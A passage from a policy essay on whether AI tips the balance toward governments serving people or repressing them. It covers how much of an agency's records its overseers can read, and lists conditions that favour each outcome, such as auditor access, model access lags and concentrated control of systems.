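Who is right depends partly on who gets the tools. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 pages on a decision and its overseers can read 1,000 of them, or 10%. If AI lets the agency write five times as much and the overseers read ten times as much, the overseers can read 20%. If only the agency has AI, they can read 2%. Faster reading also doesn't help overseers who can't get the documents, as GAO's auditors found when they asked agencies about DOGE. Most federal AI systems that affect important decisions lack some of the risk information that current rules require, so a new record-keeping rule would need a penalty for breaking it. Military and intelligence agencies,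 where misuse would matter most, could probably keep their files secret.

### What could break the symmetry

AI could do more to help governments serve people than to help anyone harm them under these conditions.

- Developers keep their strongest models from criminals for longer than public agencies take to adopt them. In cybersecurity the lead over open-weight models is about four to seven months, which is much shorter than most agencies need.
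- Governments begin with work that has little use in repression. A faster roofing permit threatens nobody, but software that sorts consultation responses by opinion could also sort a list of named critics.
- Courts, auditors and legislators get AI as early as the agencies they oversee, along with an enforceable right to see the records.
- AI systems refuse unlawful orders from everyone, including their makers and heads of state, and independent testers can confirm it.

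Other conditions would tip the balance towards harm.

- Officials stop counting the cost of mistakes, so they can use systems that are too unreliable for any public service.
- Attacks by criminals with AI persuade voters to accept surveillance, and the government keeps it after the danger has passed.
- A few people come to control the systems that replace soldiers, police officers and clerks.
- AI earns enough for the state that it no longer depends on taxing people's wages.
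- Companies that learned their trade supplying one repressive government sell the results to others, which then don't have to develop the tools themselves.
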